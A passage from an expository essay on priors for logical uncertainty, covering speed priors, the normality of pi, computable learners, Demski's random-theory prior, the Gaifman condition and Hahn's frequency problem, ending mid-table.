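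Filan, Hutter and Leike (2016), in *Loss Bounds and Time Complexity for Speed Priors*, show that, up to a constant factor, Schmidhuber's prior gives each program a weight of 2^(−2|p|)/t, so length counts twice. They propose a variant that counts it once:

S_Kt(x) = the sum over programs p that print x of 2^(−|p|)/t(p, x)

The two programs with a cost of 40 have equal weights in this sum, but Schmidhuber's prior gives the shorter one 1,024 times as much weight.

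Both priors limit how much probability can go to slow computations. In S_Kt, all the data that no program can produce within t steps have a combined prior probability of at most 1/t. An agent that can run 10²⁰ steps therefore loses at most 10⁻²⁰ of its initial probability by ignoring everything slower. The agent may still need to consider the π program, because this bound applies only before it has seen any data. Once the data have ruled out most of the fast programs, slow ones can have a much larger share of the remaining probability.

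The agent loses little accuracy from the penalty when it predicts an ordinary sequence one bit at a time. Suppose a 20-bit program prints the first n bits in n² steps. Then S_Kt gives those bits a probability of at least 2⁻²⁰/n². By the same halving argument as for Solomonoff's prior, the agent makes at most 20 + 2 log₂ n errors. For a million bits, the limit is 59 errors, compared with 20 under Solomonoff's prior and 79 under Schmidhuber's. Filan and colleagues prove that an agent using either S_Kt or Schmidhuber's prior makes at most a logarithmic number of errors on any sequence that a program can print in polynomial time, meaning within a number of steps that grows no faster than some fixed power of n.

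For random sequences, Filan and colleagues prove a guarantee only for S_Kt. Let L be the expected number of errors over n steps for a predictor that knows the true probabilities. If some program can estimate these probabilities in polynomial time, a predictor using S_Kt makes at most 2D + 2√(LD) more errors in expectation, where D grows no faster than the logarithm of n. For a million fair coin flips, L is 500,000, so if D is 40, the bound is about 9,000 extra errors. The same proof fails for Schmidhuber's prior because counting length twice squares the probabilities of random strings, turning 2⁻ⁿ into 2⁻²ⁿ. Filan and colleagues suspect that the guarantee is false for his prior.

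These theorems assume a predictor that has already seen every earlier bit, so they don't help an agent that wants to predict a later digit of π without computing the first 10¹⁰⁰. Evaluating the priors is also slow. Filan and colleagues approximate Schmidhuber's prior in time exponential in the length of the string, and S_Kt in doubly exponential time. For a typical string of 332 bits, their method for Schmidhuber's prior takes at least about 2⁶⁶⁴, or 10²⁰⁰, steps, the square of the number of digits the agent wanted to avoid computing. For sequences that a program can print in polynomial time, the time needed falls to polynomial for Schmidhuber's prior and exponential for S_Kt.

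No algorithm can approximate either prior in polynomial time on every string. If one could, a fast program could print a sequence by always choosing the bit to which the approximation gives the lower probability. The agent would get every bit wrong, although the theorem allows only a logarithmic number of errors on such a sequence.

### When listing the digits is as cheap as computing them

Under the logarithmic penalty, the π program ties with a program that lists 100 arbitrary digits at about position 10¹⁰⁰. If the π program takes one step per digit, its running time adds a penalty of log₂(10¹⁰⁰), or about 332 bits. The other program needs the same 332 bits to store its digits.

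| Start of the block | Running time of the π program, in bits | Listing 100 digits, in bits | Cheaper program |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁵⁰ | 166 | 332 | π program |
| 10¹⁰⁰ | 332 | 332 | about equal |
| 10¹⁵⁰ | 498 | 332 | listing program |

The position of the tie depends on the assumptions in this illustration. It ignores the fixed parts of both programs and the few steps needed to print a stored list. It also assumes that there is no shortcut to remote digits and that the starting position has a short description, as 10¹⁰⁰ does. If computing n digits takes n² steps, the tie moves to 10⁵⁰. It also moves there if the starting position is an arbitrary number, because the π program must then also store that number. Under Schmidhuber's prior, where length counts twice, listing the digits carries a penalty of 664 bits and the tie is at about 10²⁰⁰.

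Manfred, who by 2018 was posting as Charlie Steiner, described the general trade-off in a reply to cousin_it. A table of N mathematical results takes space proportional to N and is fast to use. The length of the shortest general program grows only like the logarithm of N, but its running time grows faster than any computable function. With most ways of adding a penalty for length to a penalty for time, the table eventually has the lower total. Steiner hoped for compromise programs that are neither tables nor brute-force searches, and thought that adding length to the logarithm of time might favor plenty of them.

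At the tie, the π program has about the same weight as any one of the 10¹⁰⁰ listing programs, so it raises the probability of the true string only from about 10⁻¹⁰⁰ to 2 × 10⁻¹⁰⁰. The time penalty therefore solves the first problem, because the unusable program no longer matters to the agent's bets.

Printing 100 zeros and printing a list of 100 digits are both fast, so S_Kt still gives the all-zeros string too high a probability, very roughly one in a million. Schmidhuber's prior makes the problem much worse. With the invented lengths above, the program for zeros has a weight of about 2⁻⁸⁰ before the small time penalty, while all the listing programs together have only about 2⁻³⁷². An agent using that prior would be almost certain that the block was one of a few very simple strings.

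### Whether π favors simple strings

One can check the preference for zeros against digits already computed. A number is normal in base 10 if every string of k digits occurs in its decimal expansion with a limiting frequency of 10⁻ᵏ. In the long run, each digit then makes up a tenth of the expansion, and 000 and 592 each start at one position in a thousand. A normal number can have a very short program. David Champernowne proved in 1933 that 0.123456789101112…, which lists the whole numbers in order, is normal in base 10. A number's low Kolmogorov complexity therefore gives no reason to expect simple blocks within it.

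Nobody has proved that π is normal in any base, but its known digits look as they should if it is. In 2016 Peter Trueb reported that the frequencies of all one-, two- and three-digit strings in the first 22.4 trillion decimal digits were consistent with normality. He found the same for about 18.7 trillion base-16 digits. A few years earlier, David Bailey and colleagues had tested roughly four trillion base-16 digits and also found no departure from normality.

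This is strong evidence against the one-in-a-million probability. If a run of 100 zeros started at one position in a million, the first 22.4 trillion digits would contain about 22 million such positions. Each would also start a 000, so the count of 000 would be about 22 million too high. In a random sequence, that count would be about 22.4 billion, with a standard deviation of about 165,000. The excess would be more than 100 standard deviations, and Trueb would have seen it.

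Another possible test compares when simple strings such as 0000000000 first appear with when randomly chosen strings of the same length do. Simple strings can take longer to appear even in random digits. The average wait until 0000000000 is complete is 11,111,111,110 digits, while for 0123456789 it is 10,000,000,000. Both strings are equally frequent in the long run, but occurrences of 0000000000 can overlap, so they come in clumps with longer gaps between them. An agent that ignored this might conclude that zeros are slightly underrepresented in π.

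The counts provide little direct evidence about blocks of 100 digits. Any particular block of that length would appear an average of about 2 × 10⁻⁸⁷ times in 22.4 trillion random digits, so its absence from the data gives the agent almost no information. Even a particular string of 14 digits is more likely to be missing than present. No finite count can establish normality, and nobody has proved that π doesn't use only two different digits from some point onwards. Bailey and colleagues concluded that a failure of normality was extraordinarily unlikely, but their model treats the digits as the product of a random process, which is close to assuming the answer.

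A proof of normality wouldn't settle the matter either, since normality concerns only limiting frequencies. A normal number would still be normal if its first googol digits were replaced with zeros. To turn the counts into a probability for the block after position 10¹⁰⁰, the agent has to assume that remote digits resemble the ones people have examined. That assumption seems to me much better than a preference for zeros, but it comes from experience with digits and not from the length of any description.

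### What computable learners give up

Preferring the simplest hypothesis that fits also has a drawback when the learner itself has to be a program. Belot's *Mechanical Turkeys* considers a learner that predicts each bit of an endless sequence before seeing it. The obvious method is to list the possible sequences from simplest to most complicated and always predict with the first one that fits the bits seen so far. With unlimited computation, the learner eventually stops making mistakes, because only finitely many wrong candidates come before the right one.

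A computable learner needs a list of sequences that a single program can compute bit by bit. No such list contains every computable sequence, because a program can use the list to print a sequence that differs from the first entry in its first bit, from the second entry in its second bit, and so on. A learner that works through the list eventually stops making errors only if the sequence it is learning is on the list.

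Other computable learners can do better. Belot uses sequences that begin with k zeros and a 1, where program number k prints the whole sequence. A learner can count the zeros, run program k and copy its output, making only one error, on the 1. No learner that works through a computable list can learn all of these sequences. The successful learner would get stuck if program k never printed anything, but that never happens with these sequences. A computable list must exclude such programs from the start, and no algorithm can identify them all.

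This example relies on a coding trick, but Belot also describes a learner that does not. After n bits, it tries the programs numbered up to log₂ n and uses one that fits those bits to predict the next. On any computable sequence, its error rate falls to zero, and it makes at most about 20 wrong predictions in the first million bits. However, program number N may not enter the search until the learner has seen 2ᴺ bits, and until then the learner may give no prediction.

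For any computable learner, there is a computable prior that gives a probability above 1/2 to whatever the learner predicts. Belot constructs one that starts at exactly 1/2 for the next bit and runs the learner's calculation. If the calculation finishes after k stages, the probability moves by 1/10ᵏ⁺¹ towards the result. A calculation that takes five stages gives the predicted bit a probability of 0.500001, and one that never finishes leaves it at 1/2. This has some appeal for logical facts, since a long calculation leaves the agent nearly undecided, but the agent stays that way even after it has the answer. Belot proves that this drawback is partly unavoidable, because a computable prior that learns more than a computable list allows must keep returning to probabilities arbitrarily close to 1/2 on some of the sequences it learns. A computable prior that learns all the sequences in the coding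 example also can't give probability 1 to the data being computable, even if the agent knows that they are.

Solomonoff's prior depends on the choice of programming language, to which its defenders reply that versions based on different languages almost surely converge as data accumulate. The prior is also uncomputable, to which they reply that it can be approximated. In *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction*, Neth (2022) argues that these replies do not work together, because computable approximations need not converge with each other.

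His argument uses a construction by the philosopher Hilary Putnam. For any computable prior, a program can print a sequence in which the prior gives each bit, given the earlier bits, a probability of at most 1/2. The prior therefore gives the whole infinite sequence a probability of zero. A different prior may give the same sequence a positive probability, and the two priors can then disagree forever.

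Putnam's construction can produce a sequence of all zeros when applied to a prior that treats every bit as a fair coin flip. A second prior might give half its weight to coin flips and half to all zeros. After 20 zeros, the probability that the next bit is zero is about 0.9999995 under the second prior and still 1/2 under the first. If the zeros continue, the probability that they never end approaches 1 under the second prior and stays at 0 under the first. Neither prior is a serious attempt to approximate Solomonoff's, and Neth shows only that convergence isn't guaranteed, not that sensible approximations usually diverge. One could require all approximations to rule out the same sequences, but Neth points out that this builds in an assumption about the world that Solomonoff's prior was meant to avoid.

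Neth doubts that a physical agent can have an uncomputable prior, which counts against the reply that the agent's real prior is the uncomputable one and approximations are just tools for reporting it. The reply from convergence, even if it worked, would not help with the digits after position 10¹⁰⁰, because convergence needs a growing supply of data and an agent that has to bet on those digits before computing them sees none of them.

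## Priors built from random theories, and what no computable prior can do

An agent can also put length weights on theories, meaning sets of sentences, instead of on single sentences or programs. Demski worked out a prior of this kind in *Logical Prior Probability*. He first considered using Solomonoff's prior to predict truth values as a string of bits, an idea cousin_it tried six years later. But Solomonoff's prior does not depend on what the bits stand for, so an agent that has accepted A would still give some probability to "not A". The order of the bits is also a problem, because Solomonoff's programs print them from first to last, while a proof search finds the consequences of A in no particular order.

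### Drawing a theory at random

Demski's process builds a theory one sentence at a time:

- Draw a sentence at random, with short sentences more likely than long ones.
- Keep it if it is consistent with the sentences kept so far, and otherwise discard it.
- Repeat forever.

The probability of a sentence is the chance that the process ever keeps it. Demski draws sentences from a simple grammar that picks each symbol with a fixed probability. Hahn (2013), in *Scientific Induction in Probabilistic Mathematics*, restates the process using the length weight µ instead of the grammar. The examples below also use µ.

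For arithmetic, the list can start with the axioms of Peano arithmetic. If the process then draws "2 + 2 = 5", it discards that sentence because it contradicts the axioms. Suppose it next draws "Peano arithmetic is consistent". If that sentence is true, the axioms can neither prove nor refute it, so the process keeps it. It then discards "Peano arithmetic is inconsistent" and everything that implies it. In another run, the process may draw the negation first and discard the original. The probability of the sentence is the share of runs that settle it as true.

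Every sentence eventually gets an answer. While a 52-bit sentence has no answer, each draw has at least a 2⁻⁵² chance of producing it, so getting an answer takes at most about 4.5 quadrillion draws on average.

The probabilities obey the three rules of coherence. A trivially true sentence contradicts nothing, so the process never discards it and sooner or later draws it, which gives it probability 1. The same holds for every theorem of the starting axioms. Once the process has kept one of two equivalent sentences, it discards whatever contradicts the other, so the other eventually joins the list and the two have equal probability. Finally, any run that keeps A also ends up with exactly one of B and "not B", and therefore with exactly one of "A and B" and "A and not B". The chances of those two outcomes add up to P(A). (Demski proves four slightly different rules, from which these follow.)

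The probabilities still depend on notation. If no other sentences bear on A, it gets a probability of 16/17 and its negation, which is 4 bits longer, gets 1/17. These at least add up to 1, but A is favored only because of how it is written. Hahn removes this preference in his main example by measuring length so that a sentence and its negation have the same weight, and A then gets 1/2.

### Why short axioms get more weight

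The process could draw any consistent sentence first, so a sentence's probability is at least its length weight. A theory with a single 30-bit axiom therefore has a probability of at least 2⁻³⁰, or about one in a billion. For a theory with three separate 30-bit axioms, the chance that they are the first three draws, in any order, is 6 × 2⁻⁹⁰, or about 5 × 10⁻²⁷. Both theories may be more likely than these figures, because the process can also reach them through other sentences that imply the axioms.

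In any coherent prior, adding an axiom to a theory can never make the theory more probable, however long or short the axiom is. Length matters when the agent compares theories that don't contain each other.

The lower bound on each probability gives the agent a guarantee like the one for Solomonoff's prior. Suppose the starting axioms place no constraints on a property B, and a true 30-bit sentence settles whether 0, 1, 2 and so on have it. The agent's prior probability for all the correct answers together must be at least that of the 30-bit sentence. If the agent learns each answer before predicting the next, the same halving argument applies, and it gives the correct answer a probability of 1/2 or less at most 30 times. This is a reason to weight theories by length, and it doesn't assume that short theories tend to be true. But it applies only to answers that the axioms leave open, and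 they already settle the last digit of the googolth prime.

Hahn lists this floor among four properties that a good prior should have. Demski's prior has this floor but lacks another of the four properties, the one about statistical trends, which a later section covers.

### A conjectured link to programs

Demski suspected that his prior is nearly the same as one built from programs. Suppose that programs may print bits in any order and state the position of each, so that (40, 1) means that bit 40 is a 1. A program might then print (40, 1) and later (40, 0). One could keep the earliest value, throw out the whole program, or keep the latest value, and each choice defines a different prior. Each prior in this list covers everything the previous one does, up to a constant factor in the probabilities, and Demski conjectured that each also covers something new. The prior that keeps the latest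 value is of little use, because no algorithm can approximate it.

Demski compares his own prior with the prior that discards self-contradicting programs. To do this, he lets a first-order sentence state how a bit string begins. A program can read random bits as sentences and print every bit that follows from them. If the sentences are inconsistent, the program eventually prints conflicting bits and is discarded, just as the random process discards contradictions. So the program-based prior gives each possible beginning of a string at least a fixed fraction of the probability that the logical prior gives it.

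The reverse is less certain. First-order sentences can describe any computation, but the description may be several times as long as the program. If it is twice as long, a string with probability 2⁻¹⁰⁰ under the program-based prior might get only about 2⁻²⁰⁰ under the logical one, and an agent using the logical prior would need about twice as much evidence to reach the same conclusion. Demski conjectures that a relation of this kind holds in general, but he calls his argument insufficiently formal. *Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty A Modification to the Demski Prior* presents a later version of his prior that draws random Turing machines (idealized computers) instead of random sentences.

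### Running the draw with a time limit

No program can carry out Demski's process exactly, because no algorithm can always tell whether a set of sentences is consistent. He approximates it by sampling. To estimate the probability of A, a program draws sentences until it gets A or "not A". After each draw it spends t steps looking for a contradiction in its list, and if it finds one, it removes the sentence it just drew. When the sample ends, the program adds 1 to its count for A or to its count for "not A", erases the list, raises t by 1 and starts again.

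The estimate is the count for A divided by the total. Both counts start at 1, so the estimate is 1/2 before the first sample. After ten samples, seven of which end in A, it is 8/12, or 0.67. (Read literally, Demski's pseudocode also counts an A that it has just removed as contradictory. That must be a slip, because his proof needs the program to go on drawing.)

As t grows, the estimates converge on the probability that the ideal process defines. Every contradiction has a proof of finite length, so the program misses fewer contradictions as t increases. The share of samples that are genuinely consistent does not shrink, so these eventually make up nearly all of the samples counted.

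Like any coherent prior that accepts the axioms, the finished prior assigns probabilities strictly between 0 and 1 only to sentences that the axioms neither prove nor disprove. The agent's uncertainty about the googolth prime therefore exists only in the unfinished estimates, which have a familiar fault.

Suppose the search has had time to find only that exactly one of the digits 1, 3, 7 and 9 is correct. If the program draws only the four sentences in Peano notation and their negations, its estimates will be near 0.94 for 1, 0.06 for 3, 0.003 for 7 and 0.0002 for 9. The contradiction check makes the estimates add up to 1, but they still favor small digits merely because Peano notation writes them with fewer symbols.

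The estimates also improve slowly. Suppose the correct digit is 7 and the search needs T steps to rule out the other three. Since t goes up by one with each sample, the program can't use that proof until it has taken about T samples. At that point its estimate for 7 is still about 0.003, and it needs about 100T samples to reach 0.99. The proof has more than 10¹⁰⁰ lines, so T is also more than 10¹⁰⁰.

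Demski regards the unfinished estimates as a partial answer to logical omniscience. If a theorem's proof is too long for the program to find, the program treats the theorem like any open sentence and judges it by how well it fits the evidence. He expects the estimate for a generalization to tend to rise as the program confirms more of its cases, but says that one can't make this precise without further assumptions. Convergence alone promises much less. A program could output any number at all for a theorem until it found the proof, then switch to 1, and it would still converge. (Logical induction, which a later section covers, does give guarantees about unfinished estimates.)

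Hahn builds the limitation into the definition of coherence instead. His mathematician considers only a limited set of sentences, and two equivalent sentences must have the same probability only if their equivalence can be proved within that set. The mathematician can then be unsure of any theorem that has no proof within the set, including the one about the googolth prime. Hahn considers it feasible to compute this version of Demski's prior, but probably not quickly, and he finds it particularly unclear how to update it quickly when a new axiom is added.

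### Settling sentences in a fixed order

*Notes on logical priors from the MIRI workshop* describes a simpler way to generate a random theory, found by Benja Fallenstein and Paul Christiano. Their method goes through all sentences in a fixed order instead of drawing them at random. If the theory so far proves or refutes the next sentence, the method skips it. Otherwise, a coin flip decides whether to add the sentence or its negation.

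Every sentence the axioms leave open gets a probability above zero. If Peano arithmetic is consistent and no earlier choice bears on the question, "Peano arithmetic is consistent" gets 1/2. A sentence's length affects its probability only through its place in the list. For example, if exactly one of three open statements A, B and C is true, going through them in that order, from shortest to longest, gives A a probability of 1/2 and B and C 1/4 each. If the coin flips make A and B false, C must be true and needs no flip. Reversing the order gives C 1/2 instead.

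The guaranteed minimum probability is much lower than in Demski's prior. A consistent sentence in the thousandth place on the list may need up to a thousand coin flips to come out the right way, so it is guaranteed a probability of only 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰. Demski's minimum is far higher if the sentence is only a few dozen bits long. Most sentences have little to do with those before them, so their probabilities will rarely be as low as the minimum, but the error bound for short axioms depended on that minimum.

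The workshop participants wanted a version for bounded agents. They proposed replacing consistency with local consistency, meaning that no short proof derives a contradiction from the theory. A theory containing the false statement that the googolth prime ends in 1 would then keep some probability, because the proof of a contradiction is far too long.

Under this rule, the coin-flipping process can get stuck. Suppose "short" means at most 100 lines, and adding either A or "not A" to a theory T gives a contradiction in 60 lines. Joining the two proofs gives a contradiction from T alone, but in roughly 120 lines, so T itself passes the test. Once the process reaches T, it can add neither A nor "not A". This can't happen if the test is full consistency, because if both extensions are inconsistent, T is inconsistent too, and the process would never have reached it.

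The participants considered adjusting earlier probabilities whenever the process got stuck. They abandoned the idea because it seemed hard to guarantee that the probabilities would settle instead of oscillating forever. A later prior by Sam Eisenstat, which *An Untrollable Mathematician* describes, returns to Demski's random draw and requires only propositional consistency. This kind of consistency concerns only how "and", "or" and "not" combine sentences, and a truth table can check it.

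### Why no program can compute a coherent prior

The philosopher Hilary Putnam set two conditions for a logic of inductive reasoning. Its language should be rich enough to express scientific hypotheses, and its probabilities should be accessible, so that the system could serve as the design for a learning machine. In *At the Edge of Putnam's Program*, Mercier, Lopez-Wild and Spiegel (2026) take the first condition to require at least the language of arithmetic and the second to require, ideally, that a program can compute the probabilities. They prove that no coherent prior that gives the axioms of Peano arithmetic probability 1 can meet both conditions.

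Suppose a program could compute such a prior to any desired accuracy. One could then use it to answer every question in arithmetic consistently:

1. List all the sentences of arithmetic.
2. For the first sentence A, compute P(A) and P(not A) more and more accurately until one of them is clearly above zero. At least one must be, since they add up to 1. Write down the corresponding sentence.
3. For the next sentence B, do the same with B and "not B", each joined by "and" to what is already on the list.
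4. Continue in this way through all the sentences.

The resulting list never contradicts the axioms, because a contradiction would have probability 0, and it contains either A or "not A" for every sentence A. But by Gödel's incompleteness theorem, no program can produce a complete and consistent list of this kind, so no program can compute the prior.

No program can even produce lower bounds that converge to each probability in a fully coherent prior over arithmetic. Since P(A) = 1 − P(not A), a lower bound for "not A" also gives an upper bound for A. The two bounds would converge to P(A), so the program could compute the prior, which is impossible. This is awkward for Lopez-Wild's proposal elsewhere to hold reasoners only to norms that some program could satisfy, because no program could satisfy full coherence over arithmetic.

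Programs can do slightly less than this. A prior is limit-computable if a program can print estimates for each sentence that converge on the sentence's probability. Mercier and colleagues construct one by going through all the sentences in order and accepting each unless the theory so far refutes it. A program has to guess that no refutation exists and revise its answers if one turns up later, but it revises each answer only finitely often. The result is a complete theory, which gives every sentence a probability of 0 or 1 and so leaves nothing to learn. They therefore mix several such theories that begin from different empirical facts, and conditioning on an observation changes the mixture. Demski's earlier sampling program defines a less arbitrary prior that is also limit-computable, apart from the program's use of random draws.

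Mercier and colleagues don't think that limit-computable probabilities are accessible in Putnam's sense. The agent can never tell how close an estimate is, or even whether it is too high or too low. Statisticians also rely on results about limits, but they usually know how fast the error shrinks as the sample grows. The estimates of a limit-computable prior have no comparable guarantee. In the example of the googolth prime, the estimate for the correct digit stayed near 0.003 for a googol samples, and the agent could not have detected the error from the numbers.

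They suggest requiring less of the agent. It might have to give B probability 1 only after it has learned both A and "A implies B", or it might spread its probability over impossible worlds, which are sets of sentences that may contradict each other. The second suggestion resembles Hacking's personally possible worlds. They have not yet found a computable prior that learns logical facts satisfactorily.

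### Learning a generalization from its cases

Another shortcoming Demski names is that, under his prior, an agent's probability for a generalization need not approach 1 as the agent sees more cases of it. An example is the consistency of Peano arithmetic, the statement that no number encodes a proof of a contradiction from the axioms. For each particular number, Peano arithmetic can prove that the number doesn't encode such a proof, so every case already has probability 1 and checking more cases changes nothing. But "some number encodes such a proof" is consistent with the axioms, so the random process sometimes keeps it, and the generalization's probability stays below 1.

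A theory with all of these sentences has models, although it sounds contradictory. The models contain objects beyond 0, 1, 2 and so on, called non-standard numbers, which first-order axioms can't exclude. The exception is one of these numbers.

The logician Haim Gaifman proposed a condition in 1964 that does. It says that the probability of a generalization is the limit of the probabilities that its first cases all hold:

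P(for every x, φ(x)) = the limit, as n grows, of P(φ(0) and φ(1) and … and φ(n))

Hutter, Ng and colleagues (2012), in *Probabilities on Sentences in an Expressive Logic*, show how this affects learning. Suppose a generalization starts with a probability of 0.3, and the probability that its first n cases all hold falls towards 0.4 as n grows. As the agent confirms more cases, its probability for the generalization rises towards 0.3/0.4, or 0.75, but never exceeds it. The remaining 0.25 is the probability of theories in which every case holds but the generalization is false. Under the Gaifman condition, the probability that the first n cases all hold falls towards 0.3 instead, so the agent's probability for the generalization rises towards 1.

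The generalization must also start with a probability above 0, since no evidence can raise a probability of 0. A prior is non-dogmatic if it gives every statement that has not been refuted a probability above 0. At full strength, this requirement conflicts with the Gaifman condition. For example, in a language that names only one object, a, the sentence "a is white, and something is not white" is consistent, so a non-dogmatic prior must give it a positive probability. Under the Gaifman condition, only named objects count, and a can't be both white and not white, so the sentence must have probability 0. In arithmetic, "Peano arithmetic is inconsistent" causes the same conflict.

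Hutter and colleagues keep the Gaifman condition and weaken non-dogmatism. For arithmetic, their weaker version requires a positive probability only for sentences that hold in some model where every number has a name. They prove that the two conditions together are necessary and sufficient for an agent to learn every generalization that holds in such a model.

Priors that meet both conditions exist. We can define one by listing all the sentences that have a suitable model, choosing one such model for each, and giving the i-th model a weight of 1/(i(i + 1)). The weights add up to 1, and every sentence on the list gets a probability of at least the weight of its own model. If the list runs from short to long, a sentence of ℓ bits comes no later than about place 2^(ℓ+1), so its probability is at least roughly 2^(−2ℓ−2). Length therefore counts about twice in the exponent, as in Schmidhuber's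 prior. This construction is not an algorithm, because no program can decide which sentences belong on the list.

If a coherent prior accepts the axioms of Peano arithmetic and satisfies the Gaifman condition, it gives probability 1 to every true sentence of pure arithmetic and 0 to every false one. Mercier and colleagues show this one layer of quantifiers at a time. They start with generalizations whose cases are each a finite calculation, so the axioms prove or refute each case. If such a generalization is true, every case has probability 1, so by the Gaifman condition the generalization does too. If it is false, the axioms refute one of its cases, so it has probability 0. The next layer is sentences of the form "there is an x such that, for every y, …". If such a sentence is true, the statement about some particular x is true and already has probability 1, so the whole sentence does too.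 If it is false, the statement about each x has probability 0, so by the Gaifman condition the whole sentence does too. Repeating the argument covers every sentence of arithmetic.

Such a prior is far beyond limit-computable. Alfred Tarski proved that no formula of arithmetic picks out the true sentences of arithmetic. If arithmetic could define the prior, "has probability 1" would be such a formula. Gaifman and Marc Snir accepted this in 1982. Their framework treats arithmetical truth as background for reasoning about empirical properties, and it requires only that the probabilities of simple empirical sentences be definable. Mercier and colleagues object that this requirement leaves out the arithmetical sentences that were the reason for having such a rich language.

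### Believing every true Π1 sentence

A weaker goal than the Gaifman condition is for an agent to learn only the simplest generalizations from their cases. Logicians call these Π1 sentences. A Π1 sentence is a claim that every number passes some test that a program can always finish, so a single failure refutes it. Examples are Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, and the consistency of Peano arithmetic. An agent that came to believe every true Π1 sentence would eventually believe that its own axioms are consistent, which the axioms themselves can't prove.

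A Π2 sentence says that for every number x there is a number y such that the pair passes a test of this kind. The twin prime conjecture is one: for every x there is a prime y, larger than x, such that y + 2 is also prime. Arbital's *Arithmetical hierarchy* points out that brute-force search is not certain to settle such a sentence either way, however long it runs. A search that finds a y for many values of x still hasn't tested the rest, and if it finds none for some x, a larger y might still work.

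At a 2013 workshop, the mathematician Will Sawin and Demski found a theorem that connects the two classes, and MIRI released a report on it in December 2014. Suppose an agent's estimates come from a program and converge, that the limits satisfy some plausible coherence conditions, and that every true Π1 sentence ends up with probability 1. Then some short, true Π2 sentences end up with probabilities arbitrarily close to 0.

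A program that refers to itself illustrates why. The program, q, computes the agent's successive probability estimates for the sentence "q prints infinitely many lines". This is a Π2 sentence, because it says that for every x there is a step by which q has printed more than x lines. Each time an estimate is below one in a million, q prints a line. Otherwise it goes on to the next estimate without printing.

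Suppose q stopped printing at some step. Then "q prints nothing after this step" would be a true Π1 sentence, and the agent's probability for it would approach 1. Its probability for "q prints infinitely many lines" would therefore approach 0, and once that fell below one in a million, q would print another line, contradicting the assumption. So q prints infinitely many lines. But q prints only when the agent's probability for that sentence is below one in a million, so the probability is that low infinitely often, and its limit is at most one in a million. The agent ends up almost certain that a true sentence is false.

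Length weights don't prevent this. Suppose the sentence about q takes 2,000 bits. Replacing one in a million with 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ makes q only slightly longer, because a short expression defines that number. Demski's floor would then require a probability of at least about 2⁻²⁰⁰⁰, but the limit is at most 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰⁰. A limit-computable, coherent prior therefore can't both learn every true Π1 sentence and give every open sentence at least its length weight.

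How much this matters in practice is hard to judge. The sentence about q is contrived, and the theorem doesn't imply that the agent would go wrong about twin primes. But a reasoner uses probabilities for open questions so that it can stay unsure without a proof, and here it becomes almost certain of something false. Demski's own prior keeps the floor but gives up the learning. It never gives "Peano arithmetic is inconsistent" a probability below that sentence's length weight, however many proofs the agent checks without finding a contradiction.

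## When short statements are treated as exceptions to a trend

If an agent learns that 90% of a long list of unrelated statements are true, but not which ones, it should presumably give each a probability of about 0.9. Demski's prior, which builds a theory from random sentences and draws short ones more often, instead gives the shortest statements a probability of about 0.5 and the longest more than 0.9. Paul Christiano raised this problem at a workshop in December 2013, and Jeremy Hahn wrote it up. MIRI's *7 new technical reports and a new paper* (2013) lists Hahn's note among seven short reports from the workshop.

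Hahn gives four properties that the participants wanted in a prior:

- A program can compute it, and can quickly approximate the effect of conditioning on a new axiom.
- It is stable as the agent considers more sentences. The probabilities approach a coherent limit that doesn't depend on the order in which the agent added the sentences.
- It has a floor. Every sentence gets at least its length weight, unless coherence forces its probability to be 0.
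- It respects frequencies. If the agent conditions on 90% of a sequence of statements being true, each statement in the sequence gets about 0.9, unless logic demands otherwise.

Suppose exactly nine of ten statements are true and the agent has proved eight of them. One of the other two must be false, so each should get probability 1/2 rather than 0.9. Hahn calls the frequency requirement subtle and hard to formalize, and the participants spent most of their discussion on it.

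Hahn considered Demski's prior closer to satisfactory than the one by Hutter and colleagues. Demski's prior has the floor and the stability, but it fails on frequencies.

### How the exceptions get used up

Let φ be a property that the axioms don't constrain, so that φ(1), φ(2), φ(3) and so on are logically independent. If a sentence and its negation count as equally long, Demski's process is equally likely to draw either, so every φ(n) gets probability 1/2. Now suppose the agent learns that exactly 90% of the first 10¹⁰⁰ statements are true, so 10⁹⁹ are false.

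The process still flips a fair coin for each statement it draws. After about 2 × 10⁹⁹ flips, it has made 10⁹⁹ statements true and 10⁹⁹ false. That uses up the exceptions, so the remaining 8 × 10⁹⁹ statements must all be true, which brings the overall share of true statements to the required 90%. If the process drew statements in a random order, each would be equally likely to be decided by a coin flip, and each would have a probability of 0.9. But it tends to draw short statements first, so coin flips usually decide the short ones, while the long ones are usually left until they must be true.

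The size of the effect depends on the notation. Suppose the process draws only the statements φ(n) and their negations, with n in ordinary decimal digits at 4 bits each. On any draw, a particular 99-digit number is then 16 times as likely to come up as a particular 100-digit number. The results are roughly as follows:

| Digits in n | Share of all the statements | Chance that a coin flip settles φ(n) | Probability of φ(n) |
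|---|---|---|---|
| 98 or fewer | 1% | nearly 100% | 0.50 |
| 99 | 9% | 88% | 0.56 |
| 100 | 90% | 12% | 0.94 |

A richer language has short names for some very large numbers. Hahn's example is a number c, the last 100 digits before the decimal point of π × 7^(7^(7^7)). Computing c would take more than 10⁶⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰ digits of π, and as far as anyone knows its digits look like those of any other number of that size. Yet the process can draw φ(c) early by using the short expression for c, so φ(c) gets about 0.5. (Hahn also uses φ(0) as an example, but his 90% covers only the statements from φ(1) onwards, so it implies nothing about φ(0).)

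The prior gives a short statement a 0.5 chance of being a counterexample to the trend. That is five times the chance the agent should allow, though it isn't the extreme confidence Hahn describes. The agent would pay up to 50 cents for a ticket that pays a dollar if φ(c) is false. If short statements are exceptions only as often as others, the ticket is worth 10 cents, and the agent loses about $400 on a thousand such tickets bought at 50 cents each.

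### A version with three statements

One reader of the note objected that Hahn had conditioned incorrectly. Suppose a fair coin settles each of three unrelated statements, a, b and c, giving eight equally likely cases. Let q be the statement that exactly one of them is true. Learning q leaves three cases, so each statement has probability 1/3. Hahn's method would start flipping coins only after the agent has learned q, which gives probability 1/2 to a and 1/4 each to b and c. In the reader's view, this uses the probability of a from before the agent learned q, but the calculation needs its probability afterwards.

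The same objection applies to the long list. If fair coin flips determine the truth values of all 10¹⁰⁰ statements, every arrangement of truth values is equally likely. If we keep only the arrangements in which exactly 90% of the statements are true, each statement has probability 0.9, because this condition treats them all alike.

Hahn admitted that he had written the note in a hurry and might have made a mistake. But he pointed out that Demski's process draws from all sentences, including q. Suppose a and q are short and b and c are long, so that the process settles them in the order a, q, b, c. It flips a coin for a and another for q, because q can be true or false whatever the result for a. It then flips a coin for b, and another for c, if logic still allows that sentence to be either true or false.

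| Case in which q is true | Coins for a, b and c only | Coins in the order a, q, b, c |
|---|---|---|
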